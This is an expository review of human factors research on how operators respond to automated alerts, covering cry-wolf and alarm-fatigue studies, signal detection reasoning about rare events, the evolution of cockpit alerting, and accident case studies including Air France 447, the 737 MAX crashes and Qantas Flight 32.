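Manzey and colleagues repeated the chemical-plant experiment with 80 new participants to test the effect of checking directly. Before deciding, participants could now open an image that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. This took about eight seconds, during which they had to pause the other task.

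The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. When 90 per cent of the alerts were false, participants still checked most of them, and nobody ignored nine in ten. They made the right decision on 98 per cent of alerts. Participants with more precise monitors did worse, making the right decision on 82 per cent of alerts at 70 per cent precision and 87 per cent at 90 per cent precision. They were more likely to send containers for reworking without checking first, although this was the most common response only at 90 per cent precision.

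This asymmetry surprised the researchers. Someone who complies with every alert without checking will be wrong one time in ten if precision is 90 per cent, and so will someone who ignores every alert without checking if precision is 10 per cent. The penalty in the experiment was the same for either mistake, yet people accepted the risk of a needless repair and made some effort to avoid the risk of a miss.

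Checking took time. Participants in the groups where half or fewer of the alerts were real completed an average of 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the groups from the first experiment that could not check. An organisation that measured only how well its operators handled alerts would have seen an improvement and missed the fall in their other work.

Two further experiments had 60 participants each. The first raised the time for a check to about 14 seconds, which reduced checking only slightly. The second added a third task, which had a larger effect. At 10 per cent precision, participants in the second experiment ignored most alerts, and 3 of the 12 people in that group ignored more than nine in ten. At 30 per cent precision, checking remained the most common response. People seem to skip even quick checks when they are busy, though they will put up with slow ones if they have time.

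Workload also affected how much participants relied on the monitor. In the less busy version, when the share of correct silences fell from 98 to 93 per cent, participants went from checking none of the containers the monitor had passed to checking about 40 per cent. With the extra task, they checked only about 9 per cent after the same drop, so they mostly went on trusting the monitor despite its misses.

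These are favourable conditions for checking. The image was always correct and available, and a student lost a few points for a wrong decision. Security analysts may spend twenty minutes investigating an alert and still not know whether it was real.

Operators have no way to check whether some alerts are true. Manzey and colleagues give the examples of a smoke detector in a remote place and an icing alert in a cockpit. For such alerts, they recommend a binding rule to respond every time if misses are much worse than false alerts, so that the operator doesn't have to decide how much to trust each one. Airline crews already follow such a rule for the system that warns of an imminent collision.

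How much an ignored alert matters also depends on whether the operator already knew about the event. Suppose an air traffic controller sees two aircraft converging and tells one to turn, and a moment later an alert sounds for the same pair. The controller is right to ignore it, but a researcher counting unanswered alerts would record a lapse in compliance, even though the controller may trust the monitor completely. To show a cry-wolf effect, a study of real work has to establish that the operator did not already know about the event, and compare the response with what the same people do when alerts are more often real.

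### Nurses and bedside monitors

Hospitals are a good place to look for the cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory. Bedside monitors track heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen, and most of their alerts require no action from the nurse. Medical writers call the effect alarm fatigue. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, noted that people in medicine regard it as a major threat to patients but have little data showing that it exists.

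In a study at a children's hospital, Bonafide and his co-workers compared the number of non-actionable alerts a nurse had recently received for a patient with the time the nurse took to respond to later alerts for the same patient. They called the study exploratory because the sample was too small for a statistical model that could separate the effect of those alerts from other causes of delay. For example, a restless child may set off many non-actionable alerts and also keep the nurse busy, so the nurse could respond more slowly without having lost any trust in the monitor.

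*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), a later study from the same hospital, used 551 hours of video of 38 nurses caring for 100 children. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 50 of the 11,745 alerts, or about 1 in 235, called for action, and that the median response time, adjusted for other factors, was 10.4 minutes.

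That is a slow response to a device meant to warn of a threat to life. The delay is consistent with the cry-wolf effect, but also with busy nurses knowing their patients. Response times varied with the circumstances, including whether the child was receiving complex care, which suggests that nurses did not treat every alert as equally worthless. Because the ward's monitors issued hardly any actionable alerts, the study could not show how quickly the same nurses would have responded to monitors that were usually right.

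The researchers measured response times to alerts that sounded while the nurse was outside the room. Judging by the chemical-plant experiments, this is close to the worst case. The nurse can't see the child, so may well learn something from the alert, but checking it means leaving another patient and walking to the room. Precision on this ward was also only 0.4 per cent, far below the 10 per cent that was the lowest tested in the laboratory studies.

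### Rare events are easy to miss even without false alerts

People also miss real events because they are rare, even if they have never received a false alert. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for occasional faint signals detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described a related problem, the low-prevalence effect, in which people who search one image after another, as baggage screeners do, miss a larger share of the targets when few of the images contain one.

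The vigilance decrement is a decline in a person's ability to detect targets over time. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare than when they are common, and it doesn't require a long shift. Neither depends on distrust of an automated monitor, because both can occur when a person inspects the raw images or signals without one.

Signal detection theory explains a good part of the low-prevalence effect. A person examining log-ins has a threshold, just as a monitor does, and the best threshold is higher when thefts are rarer. Take an examiner with a d′ of 3 who considers a miss and a false report equally bad. If half of the log-ins are thefts, the best threshold misses 7 per cent of them. If one in ten is a theft, it misses 22 per cent, and if one in a hundred is, it misses 51 per cent. The examiner's eyesight, skill and effort are the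 same in all three cases. (These figures come from the formula in the previous section. Real people may shift their thresholds less than the formula says, or may also give up searching sooner when they hardly ever find anything.)

In this account, the examiner is behaving reasonably if the two errors matter equally, but the employer almost certainly doesn't weigh them equally. Telling the examiner that a missed theft is far worse than a false report should lower the threshold for reporting. But the examiner sees every day that suspicious log-ins turn out to be harmless, which tends to raise it.

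The effects of rare faults and of distrust in alerts are easy to confuse because the two usually occur together. In the chemical-plant experiments, the researchers lowered the alerts' precision by making faults rarer, so the participants who saw the most false alerts also saw the fewest real faults. Dixon and colleagues kept failures at half of the trials in every group, so rarity cannot explain why the students with false alerts were slow.

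The second chemical-plant experiment shows something like the reverse. With a precision of 10 per cent, only about 1 container in 20 was faulty, yet people made almost no mistakes on the alerts they received. Anyone who opened the image could see clearly whether the container was faulty, so a cautious threshold could do no harm. Rarity is a danger mainly when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is in a cluttered X-ray image or a log-in that might belong to a traveller.

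### Why removing false alerts may not be enough

If people distrust a monitor because most of its alerts are false, filtering out false alerts should make them trust it more. Whether filtering also helps them recognise real events depends on which false alerts it removes.

If the company's staff examine everything the log-in monitor reports at its strict threshold, they will see 75 thefts and about 10,000 false alerts. With a d′ of 3 and equal weight on both errors, they would recognise about 34 of the thefts and dismiss the other 41. If the company then buys a filter that removes nine-tenths of the false alerts and, on a generous assumption, none of the thefts, 1 alert in 14 will be real.

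If the filter uses evidence the staff don't have, and so removes difficult and easy cases alike, the staff can be less sceptical. By the same formula, they would then recognise about 55 of the 75 thefts.

But a filter may remove only the false alerts that are easy to recognise, such as an employee logging in from a known laptop at home, which the staff would have dismissed in a second. Their mistakes come from borderline cases, where a theft and an ordinary log-in look much the same, and the filter removes none of these. At the staff's threshold, there are still as many thefts as ordinary log-ins that look just like them, so the best threshold doesn't change and the staff still miss 41 thefts. The filter saves them a great deal of time and raises precision tenfold, but they catch no more thefts unless they use that time to examine the remaining alerts more closely.

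Filtering also leaves the number of real events unchanged. If the staff saw one theft a day before, they will see at most one a day afterwards, with longer quiet stretches between alerts. Those stretches could worsen the vigilance decrement.

No real filter is perfect. If it removes five of the thefts along with the false alerts, nobody will see those five unless the staff search the discarded alerts. They are unlikely to do that, because they have good reason to rely on a filter that is nearly always right. Complacency of the kind Colcombe describes therefore becomes a risk at the filter as well as at the monitor.

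The company could instead plant staged thefts among the alerts to make apparent thefts more common. To raise their share from under 1 per cent to 10 per cent, it would need to add about 1,040 staged thefts to the 10,075 alerts. If the staff adjusted their threshold fully, they would recognise about 58 of the real thefts instead of 34. They would also report about 130 innocent log-ins as thefts, up from about 9, and would have a tenth more alerts to examine.

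## Cockpit alerts: noticing and understanding several at once

Most of the experiments on false alerts gave each volunteer one monitor and one kind of alert, whose meaning was clear. An airliner can issue hundreds of different alerts, some of which a pilot may encounter only in a simulator, and a single fault can set off several at once. Flight recorders capture which alerts came on and what the pilots said and did next, so aviation accidents leave an unusually full record of how alerts fail.

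### How cockpit alerts multiplied

In 1976 Boeing surveyed the alerts on nine types of airliner for the FAA, counting lights, sounds, warning flags on instruments and the coloured bands that mark ranges on a dial. *Aircraft Alerting Systems Criteria Study* (Veitengruber, Boucek and Smith, 1977) reports that warnings nearly doubled between the narrow-body jets and the first wide-body jets, and that cautions and advisories increased substantially with each new design.

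Bigger aircraft have more equipment to monitor, but size explains only part of the growth in alerts. The four-engined 747 had far more than twice as many alerts as the twin-engined 737, though Boeing designed both in the mid-1960s. The 737's designers had automated many of its controls so that two pilots could fly it alone, while the 747's designers kept its cockpit similar to the 707's so that senior 707 crews could switch to it easily.

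Some of the growth came from equipment that airlines wanted for other reasons. More complex autopilots and navigation systems could fail in new ways, and each needed a red flag to show its own failures. These flags were the main reason for the increase in warnings. On the DC-10, McDonnell Douglas saved weight by replacing a mechanical part of the flap system with an electronic one, which needed two more lights. New regulations also added alerts.

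Designers also disagreed about the pilot's role. The British BAC 1-11 seems to have been designed to give pilots just enough information to fly. The DC-9 and the 737 gave them much more detail about each system, so that they could try to resolve faults in flight and keep better records for the mechanics. These more detailed alerts may be useful to the airline even if the crew can do nothing about them in the air.

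No airline flew all nine types, so the data came from several airlines. Some of the smaller differences between aircraft may reflect what each airline had ordered, but that is unlikely to explain a near doubling of warnings.

Sounds were the worst problem. Each aircraft had between 9 and 17 sound alerts, and only five had more or less the same meaning everywhere: a bell for an engine fire, a clacker for excessive speed, horns for an unsafe take-off or landing configuration, and a voice, with a warble or tone, for nearby ground. Together, the nine types had more than a dozen horns and more than a dozen chimes. Several aircraft had sounds with no light to identify them.

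The pilots Veitengruber and colleagues consulted all agreed that there were too many alert sounds. Most would accept four but preferred one. Even the most proficient doubted that they could quickly interpret the rarer sounds under stress.

Only recent 737s and a few 727s had a rule for which sound should come first if several conditions arose together. Even the 737's rule let four sounds play at once: the fire bell, the overspeed clacker and one sound from each of two ranked groups.

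The 1977 study also reports a survey in which 46 airlines described 270 operational problems with their alerts. Veitengruber and colleagues class 146 of the problems as "false positive" warnings and 36 as "false negative" ones, but they define a false positive as a failure to report a real hazard and a false negative as a nuisance alert, the reverse of normal usage. It is unclear whether the labels or the definitions are swapped, so the figures don't show whether the airlines had more problems with nuisance alerts or with missing ones.

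### Central displays and the hazards they left out

Boeing's main response was the engine indicating and crew alerting system (EICAS), introduced with the 757 and 767 in the early 1980s. It collects messages about failed equipment on a single screen that both pilots can see. Airbus has a similar system, the electronic centralized aircraft monitor (ECAM). Both rank alerts by urgency and can hold some back during certain phases of flight. Central alerting made alerts easier to read, but according to Mumaw and colleagues, it also helped to justify removing the flight engineer, who had been one of the people reading them.

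These displays organized alerts about failures of the aircraft's systems, such as its hydraulics and electrics, but not alerts about the flight path, which tell the pilot that the aircraft is flying too slowly, banking too steeply or getting too close to the ground. The pilot has to respond to all of these hazards by moving the flight controls, yet even the newest airliners report them through an assortment of voices, tones, lights and changes to the instruments. Mumaw and colleagues trace how these alerts developed separately on Boeing aircraft.

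| Hazard | Earliest models compared | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Low airspeed | No alert | Colour change on the airspeed scale in the 1980s; sound, light and message from 1989 |
| Unreliable airspeed (a fault makes the speed reading wrong) | No alert | Message alone from 1994; sound and light from 1997; message naming the fault directly from 2011 |
| Steep bank | No alert | Optional voice from 1987; voice and display from 1989; voice giving the direction to roll from 2017 |
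| Approach to a stall | Shaking control column | Red markings on the flight display from 1982 |
| Nearby ground | Voice and red light | Red text on the flight display from 1982; a terrain database later gave earlier alerts |

Each date is for the first model to receive the change, and many aircraft never received it. An airliner can stay in service for 30 years or more, and airlines may decline optional upgrades. New aircraft can also lack the latest alerts. The 737 Next Generation entered service in 1998 with only a visual alert for low airspeed, nine years after the 747-400 introduced an alert that also made a sound. Boeing could do this because the rules let a new version of an existing type keep much of its older certification basis. In 2010, after safety data had shown that pilots did not always notice the visual alert, Boeing offered an optional voice alert.

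Designers were slow to add flight path alerts, partly because some hazards were difficult to detect reliably and partly because they assumed that pilots were already watching their speed and bank angle and would correct any deviation. Mumaw presented this assumption as a significant cause in his 2017 interim paper, but in the 2019 final report he and his co-authors write that they know of no document showing that it influenced the designs. They infer it from the long delay in adding these alerts.

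Suppliers still add cockpit alerts separately, such as spoken runway alerts and sounds that accompany text messages from air traffic control, sometimes after an aircraft has left the factory. People try to fit each new alert into the existing scheme, but nobody has redesigned the flight-path alerts together, as Boeing did with the alerts for system failures. A list of future aviation hazards published by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR includes both the growing number of cockpit alerts and the lack of harmonised certification requirements for prioritising them.

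### Where alerting failed in accidents

Mumaw's interim paper counts 54 alerting failures in 42 of 46 events and assigns most of them to one of his five steps. The final report applies nearly the same scheme to 28 events in which pilots lost track of the aircraft's speed, energy or attitude (its angle to the horizon), and finds 52 failures.

| What went wrong | Interim paper (46 events) | Final report (28 events) |
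|---|---|---|
| There was no alert | 17 | 17 |
| The pilot did not detect the alert | 11 | 10 |
| The pilot did not understand it | 6 | 4 |
| The pilot chose the wrong action | 16 | 16 |
| The pilot gave it too low a priority | 0 | 0 |
| The pilot carried out the right action badly | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 54 | 52 |

The two columns do not independently confirm each other, because both sets come from largely the same pool of accidents and both favour large aircraft. The final report's selection also favoured newer aircraft and accidents with more deaths.

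Absent alerts account for about a third of the failures in each column. In the final report, the aircraft had no alert for the hazard in 13 of the 17 cases. In two more the alert malfunctioned, and in the other two it came too late for the crew to recover. Removing unnecessary alerts alone would not have helped these crews.

The loss-of-control events provide little direct evidence of overload. Mumaw and his co-authors had categories for alerts that another signal masked and for alerts that the crew confused with a different one, dismissed as a nuisance, or gave too low a priority, but all four categories are empty.

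Five flight-path hazards account for 43 of the 52 failures, and designers had provided the fewest alerts for those hazards. Loss-of-control accidents are therefore poor evidence about the effects of too many alerts about hydraulics and electrics, and they don't show that overload is harmless.

The coding also makes overload hard to see. A failure counts as one of priority only if the accident report shows that the pilot detected the alert, understood it and knew what to do, but attended to something less important. Reports on busy pilots seldom contain that much evidence. In the interim set, one pilot silenced an alert about a steep bank, and nobody then acted on it. Mumaw coded this as a failure to understand. In two other events, crews continued a landing approach that was too fast or too high despite continuous alerts. He coded these as failures to detect, though he allowed that the crews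 may have heard the alerts and chosen to ignore them.

All 28 loss-of-control events contained an alerting failure, although crews recovered from two of the hazards within them. Like the interim figures, these counts do not measure how often alerting fails in ordinary flying.

Reports of less serious events give a more mixed picture. *Flight Deck Crew Alerting* (1994) drew on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects crews' accounts of problems. It found six kinds of problem: alerts that distracted crews, alerts that crews missed, hazards without alerts, faulty rules for suppressing alerts, alerts that sounded too much alike, and several alerts at once. The consequences included abandoned take-offs and deviations from the assigned height or heading. These reports cannot show how common each problem is either, because pilots decide what to send, but they show that missing alerts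 and multiple alerts both trouble crews on flights that end safely.

Missing and undetected alerts also occur in newer aircraft. Of the 22 aircraft in the loss-of-control set with one of these failures, 8 were built after 2000. We cannot say whether newer designs are safer in this respect without knowing how many aircraft of each age were flying.

### How a missing alert leads to a harder one

Stalls were the most common hazard in the final report, occurring in 16 of the 28 events. In 11 of them, the aircraft first became too slow, and the crew either received no low-speed alert or did not notice one.

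Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 was approaching Amsterdam in 2009 with a target speed of 144 knots. At 127 knots a box on the airspeed scale began to flash, but there was no sound, and the crew, who were behind with a checklist, did not notice it. At 108 knots the control column shook to warn of an approaching stall. The crew noticed this, but they were now near the ground, and they carried out the recovery badly and the aircraft crashed. An earlier caution might have prompted them to add power in time.

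Asiana Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013, had an audible low-speed alert. It sounded when the aircraft had slowed to 114 knots, well below its target speed of 137. The pilots noticed the alert, but the aircraft was only about 120 feet above the runway, too low to recover.

Mumaw and colleagues suggest adding an alert that sounds during approach when airspeed drops well below the pilots' target. They point out that airliners already have an alert for straying from the selected altitude but no equivalent for airspeed. However, pilots could come to ignore an earlier low-speed alert, as with the altitude tone, if it often sounded when they were already correcting their speed.

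The stall alert had almost the opposite record to the low-speed alert, as none of the stall failures involved a pilot missing it. Boeing has used a shaking control column for this alert since the earliest of the jets compared, and pilots can both hear and feel it. In nine cases the pilot took the wrong action, and in three the pilot took the right action but did it poorly. The report attributes the wrong actions mainly to training. In two cases the pilots had received no training in the appropriate response.

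### Alerts that pilots do not hear

Of the ten undetected alerts in the final report, five were visual alerts with no sound, so pilots could miss them by looking elsewhere. The other five are much harder to explain because they were ground-proximity alerts, which are among the loudest and most persistent in the cockpit, and they came on at least seven seconds before the aircraft hit the ground or recovered.

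In all five of those events, the crew had abandoned a landing and started to climb when the aircraft pitched down. One, a Tatarstan Airlines flight, pitched to 75 degrees below the horizon. The pilot either pushed the nose down or failed to correct it while the alert sounded. The only aircraft to recover, an Icelandair flight, descended to 321 feet before the first officer's strong inputs brought the nose up.

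Inattentional deafness is the failure to notice an audible sound because attention is fully engaged elsewhere. In a 2014 simulator study, Frédéric Dehais and colleagues found that pilots dealing with a difficult landing could miss a sound they would otherwise have heard easily. Mumaw cites this study to explain why crews kept flying towards the ground while an alert was active. On this account, pilots do not notice the alert, however loud it is, because they have no attention to spare for it.

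The accident reports suggest another cause, the somatogravic illusion. When an aircraft accelerates quickly, the inner ear cannot distinguish the acceleration from a backward tilt, so a pilot who cannot see the horizon may feel that the nose is rising steeply. This is a known danger when a crew abandons a landing and applies full power. The pilot may push the nose down to correct a climb that is not happening. That pilot might hear "pull up" clearly but be unable to reconcile it with the feeling that the nose is already pointing steeply upward.

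Investigators could not ask most of these pilots what they had heard, and Mumaw and colleagues call their own judgements about these events more subjective than the others. Both causes may have contributed, since an illusion can also absorb a pilot's attention. Neither cause gives much reason to expect a louder voice alert to help.

A second pilot provides some protection, as the Icelandair flight shows, but only if that pilot can get the flight path changed. In the final report, there were 23 events where it was clear who was flying and either pilot could have been. The captain was flying in 22 of them, even though captains and first officers usually take turns. In three cases the captain had taken over as things got worse. Mumaw and colleagues call the pattern remarkable and do not explain it. One possibility is that first officers are slower to correct captains than captains are to correct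 first officers, so an alert that only the first officer has noticed may not lead to action.

### Working out what an alert means

A pilot who hears an alert may still need several seconds to find out what it refers to. The best measurement of that delay among these studies comes from air traffic control. *The Impact of Alerting Design on Air Traffic Controllers’ Response* (Kearney, Li and Lin, 2016) examined a system used in five European countries. The system gave the same four beeps whether two aircraft were on course to meet, an aircraft was too low, or an aircraft was about to enter restricted airspace. The researchers feared that a controller might misjudge which danger the beeps meant, or just silence them.

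In one study, 77 qualified controllers in Ireland each saw three radar pictures containing 18 aircraft, one for each kind of danger, and marked the aircraft responsible as soon as the alert sounded. Some heard the existing beeps. For others, a synthetic voice replaced the middle two beeps with "conflict", "altitude" or "airspace", without changing the alert's length.

The spoken word made controllers significantly faster at finding the aircraft in the conflict and restricted-airspace cases. Experience had no significant effect on response time in either case, so the delay was not just a beginner's problem.

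Kearney and colleagues conclude that the spoken alert helps controllers better understand the situation and what will follow. Their measurements support a narrower claim, that the spoken alert helps controllers find the right aircraft on a still picture, because they know from the word what danger to search for. The controllers knew that an alert was coming, heard only one at a time, and did not have to resolve the conflict. Two voices at once might be harder to follow than two sets of beeps, particularly in a cockpit where the pilots are talking to each other and to a controller.

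Sometimes an alert needs to tell the pilot what to do, as "pull up" does, rather than only name the hazard. Four of the pilots in the loss-of-control events responded to a dangerous bank by rolling the aircraft further over. The usual alert, "bank angle", leaves the pilot to work out which way to roll, and a disoriented pilot may get that wrong. Boeing's newer alert, which begins at 45 degrees of bank, calls "roll left" or "roll right" and displays an arrow.

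A command from an alerting system works only if the pilot obeys it, and pilots can check it against their other instruments. Amy Pritchett's *Pilot situation awareness and alerting system commands* (1998) describes three experiments on what happens when a command appears to conflict with the information on the pilot's displays. Manufacturers often add better displays and better alerts together, expecting each to make flying safer. Pritchett argues that safety does not improve as expected if the two seem to contradict each other.

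An alert and a display can seem to conflict even when both are working properly. Suppose a collision-avoidance system commands a climb while the traffic display shows the other aircraft apparently passing at a safe distance. The system may have calculated that the other aircraft is turning, which is not yet obvious on the display, so the command looks to the pilot like a false alert. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, a related simulator study, used a collision-avoidance task to examine why pilots do not follow such commands. It notes that a pilot who departs from a command changes how the whole system behaves, so the system may perform worse than its designers predicted.

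This complicates the advice to give operators an easy way of checking an alert. In the chemical-plant experiments, people checked alerts against an image that was always right, and they made few mistakes. A cockpit display shows only part of the information the alerting system uses, so a pilot who checks a true alert against it may become more confident that the alert is false.

### Air France Flight 447

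In June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The stall alert sounded repeatedly, but the crew never mentioned it. The aircraft fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

Mumaw and colleagues record two alerting failures on this flight. The crew took the wrong action in response to the unreliable airspeed, and they did not understand the stall alert, which the researchers attribute to insufficient training.

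The stall alert was also confusing in a way that training had not covered. When the measured airspeed became very low, the aircraft's computers treated the sensor readings as invalid and the alert stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which is the correct response, the readings became valid and the alert started again. Anyone using the alert to judge whether an action was working would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

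### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Unreliable airspeed was difficult to report even on aircraft with a central display. For years, EICAS messages did not directly indicate that the airspeed was wrong, and according to Mumaw and colleagues they could get lost among messages about the fault's consequences, which might seem unrelated. The crew therefore had to infer the cause from many symptoms. Two accidents involving the Boeing 737 MAX, which updated a 1960s design and had no EICAS display, made this problem notorious.

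Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor on the left side of its nose. This sensor measures the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and a wing stalls when that angle is too great. The left sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high, while the right sensor was working correctly.

The false reading first set off the stall alert on the captain's side. His control column began to shake at about the moment the aircraft left the ground and kept shaking for most of the flight. The aircraft's computers also use the angle of attack to correct the air pressure measurements from which they calculate speed and height. The captain's speed and height therefore differed from the first officer's, and messages appeared warning of the airspeed and altitude disagreements.

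After the crew retracted the flaps, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also activated. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose when it detected an excessive angle of attack. It used only one of the two sensors at a time, and on this flight that was the faulty one. Each time the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS waited briefly, then pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

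The crew had a false stall alert and two messages about disagreeing instruments, while the aircraft kept pitching down. No alert identified the faulty sensor or reported that MCAS was operating. The pilots could not have guessed that it was, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

The Lion Air crew had too many alerts but lacked one that was much closer to the cause and might have explained the others. Boeing had intended the 737 MAX to display a message when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not.

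On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, one of its angle-of-attack sensors also began to give false readings. The control column shook and MCAS pushed the nose down. This crew knew about MCAS from the bulletins that followed the first accident and switched off the electric motor that moves the tail. They then could not bring the nose up by hand, turned the motor back on, and lost control. All 157 people on board died.

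In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board published a report on the assumptions behind the 737 MAX's safety assessment. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement, trim against it and, if it continued, switch off the trim motor. It tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore had to deal with a nose that kept dropping, but not with the shaking control column and instrument-disagreement messages that the fault would also have caused.

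In effect, Boeing had measured how pilots respond to one problem when there are no other alerts. The Board concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how multiple alerts and indications could affect the pilots' response. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider all the alerts a fault could produce when estimating how crews will react to it. It also called for better tools to help pilots identify which failure matters most.

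On the evening before the Lion Air accident, another crew flew the same aircraft safely to Jakarta despite the faulty sensor, a shaking control column and MCAS repeatedly lowering the nose. The captain switched off the trim motor, and the column kept shaking for the rest of the flight. Unlike the next crew, they had the advantage of a third pilot, who was travelling off duty in the cockpit.

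## Procedures that follow an alert

Once pilots have noticed an alert and worked out what it refers to, they can usually follow a checklist, written by the manufacturer or the airline, that lists the actions to take in order. The non-profit Flight Safety Foundation says that one crew member usually reads each item aloud and another confirms that someone has taken the action. This makes a tired or distracted crew less likely to skip a step.

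A checklist also lets engineers do much of the thinking before an emergency. They can spend months studying how a hydraulic pump fails and what the pilots should do about it. The pilots then only have to recognise the fault and find the right page or, on newer aircraft, read the checklist that appears on a screen with the alert. A checklist no longer has this advantage when the crew can't match what they see to a fault that the engineers foresaw, or when the steps take longer than the time available.

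### How often the checklist is enough

*The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) describes NASA research on what happens when crews use these procedures. The research includes a review of 107 incident reports, divided into "textbook" emergencies and others. A textbook emergency generally involved one malfunction that crews had practised in a simulator and that had a good checklist. The people involved handled 19 of the 22 textbook emergencies well, but only 6 of the 85 others.

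The gap is too large to ignore, but it doesn't measure how often crews fail, because the reports were submitted voluntarily to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Events also counted as badly handled if the fault lay with the checklist or someone outside the cockpit.

Training prepares crews mainly for textbook cases, and they rarely practise a fault that has no checklist. To fit the required exercises into a session, instructors present one malfunction after another and often reset the simulator before the crew has finished dealing with the current one. In the simulator, the checklist nearly always works, and the light goes out or the engine fire stops.

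Stress makes unfamiliar situations harder to handle. Burian and colleagues cite research showing that stress narrows attention, so a pilot may concentrate on one instrument and overlook others that matter. People under stress can also hold less information in mind, and for less time, but their well-practised physical skills are affected much less. A frightened pilot may therefore fly competently but struggle to work out how much runway the aircraft needs with wet tarmac and reduced flaps.

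Checklist writers face difficult choices. Pilots can start memorised steps at once but may forget one under stress. A short checklist leaves more time for flying but may omit reminders the crew will need later. For example, a hydraulic failure in cruise can affect the flaps, brakes and steering at landing, and a busy crew may not remember that without a written reminder. In 2005 checklist writers had no standard for balancing brevity, memorised steps and written detail. Burian adds in *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* that many of their expectations about how crews use checklists do not match what happens in real emergencies.

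### Several checklists at once

When one fault sets off several alerts, the crew has to decide which checklist to do first. Interruptions also become more likely, and a pilot who looks away to answer the radio may return to the wrong line. Checklists can also distract the crew from other tasks. One pilot reported trying to help the captain with a confusing hydraulics procedure and missing an instruction to cross a point on the route at 11,000 feet.

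A procedure that solves one problem can create another. One crew followed a checklist for cockpit smoke while their aircraft was on the ground. The checklist included switching off two fans, one of which was the main source of cooling for the electronic equipment on the ground. The equipment overheated, which required a further procedure. The step was suitable in flight, but nobody had written a version for use on the ground.

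Sometimes a crew has hardly any time to read checklists. In April 1988, an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 that was levelling off at 24,000 feet. The crew estimated that they completed all or significant parts of 17 checklists in the 13 minutes before landing, an average of 46 seconds each. They did most of this from memory. One crew member told Burian's team that she had looked at the emergency checklists only twice.

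### Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010, about four minutes after Qantas Flight 32 left Singapore for Sydney, a turbine disc burst in one of the Airbus A380's engines. Fragments went through the left wing and the belly and damaged about 650 wires. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), reconstructed what the crew did next from aircraft data and the pilots' recollections. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and had overwritten this part of the flight by the time it stopped.

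ECAM, the Airbus alerting display, shows the crew the procedure for the most important alert. They must complete that procedure before starting the next. If a more important alert appears, its procedure replaces the one on the screen, and if an alert disappears, the crew may abandon its procedure. The pilot who is not flying reads out each step, carries it out and marks it complete. For some switches, both pilots must agree that they have the right one before either moves it.

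The first ECAM alert was for an overheated turbine in the second engine. The procedure was to reduce the engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. During the wait, a fire warning appeared for a second or two and vanished, and the 30 seconds started again. The crew decided to shut the engine down, and while they were doing so, a new engine failure message appeared. They then tried to discharge both fire extinguisher bottles into the engine, twice each, but never received confirmation that either had worked.

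| Minutes after the first message | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly all the alerts have cleared and come back |
| 9 | The crew opens the engine page to check whether ECAM is working properly |
| 17 | The aircraft enters a holding pattern |
| 36 | The crew reaches the end of the list and starts reviewing the aircraft's status |
| 73 | The crew has completed all the required actions and begins to understand the damage |
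| 106 | The aircraft lands |

The ATSB says all the initial procedures took about 50 minutes, somewhat longer than the 36 minutes in its own reconstruction. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, estimated that there were more than 120 checklists, according to Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2016). Even over 73 minutes, that would average at most about 36 seconds per checklist, so either many were very short or his estimate is high.

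An alert about the yellow hydraulic system puzzled the crew, because engines on the right wing power that system and the damage was on the left. They suspected that ECAM might be faulty. After looking at the engine and hydraulic pages and discussing it, they decided this was unlikely and continued with the displayed procedures.

The crew were more cautious about fuel. A reset of the aircraft's fuel computer had brought back procedures they had already completed. They spent eight minutes with the fuel page open, trying to understand the damage before touching anything. The second officer went into the cabin to look and saw a trail of fuel about half a metre wide coming from the left wing. The crew had begun a fuel transfer early on, as part of the engine failure procedure, but declined to start any more because they didn't know whether the fuel system was intact.

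Airbus told the ATSB that every message was valid because it corresponded to an actual condition of the aircraft. De Crespigny disagrees, writing in *Technical Lessons from QF32* (2015), on his website QF32.aero, that he thinks failed sensors led to incorrect fuel and hydraulic checklists. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a true message can still lead to a harmful step. For example, a message might correctly report that one wing holds more fuel than the other, but the usual remedy of moving fuel across would be a mistake if the receiving tank were leaking.

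After finishing the list, the crew started choosing the system pages themselves to find out what had failed and what still worked. De Crespigny told Flight Safety Australia that he had remembered Gene Kranz, a NASA flight director, asking his team what was still working on the spacecraft after the explosion on Apollo 13. In the A380, he said, this approach meant you could "build yourself basically a Cessna out of the parts that are left".

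Five pilots were in the cockpit, instead of the usual three for this flight, because a check captain was assessing de Crespigny and a more senior one was supervising the check captain. De Crespigny and the first officer worked through the alerts while the others inspected the damage, spoke to the passengers and calculated the landing distance. The ATSB thought the two would probably have responded in much the same way without the other three, though they might have stayed in the air longer or dropped less important tasks. De Crespigny says any Qantas crew would have been just as successful.

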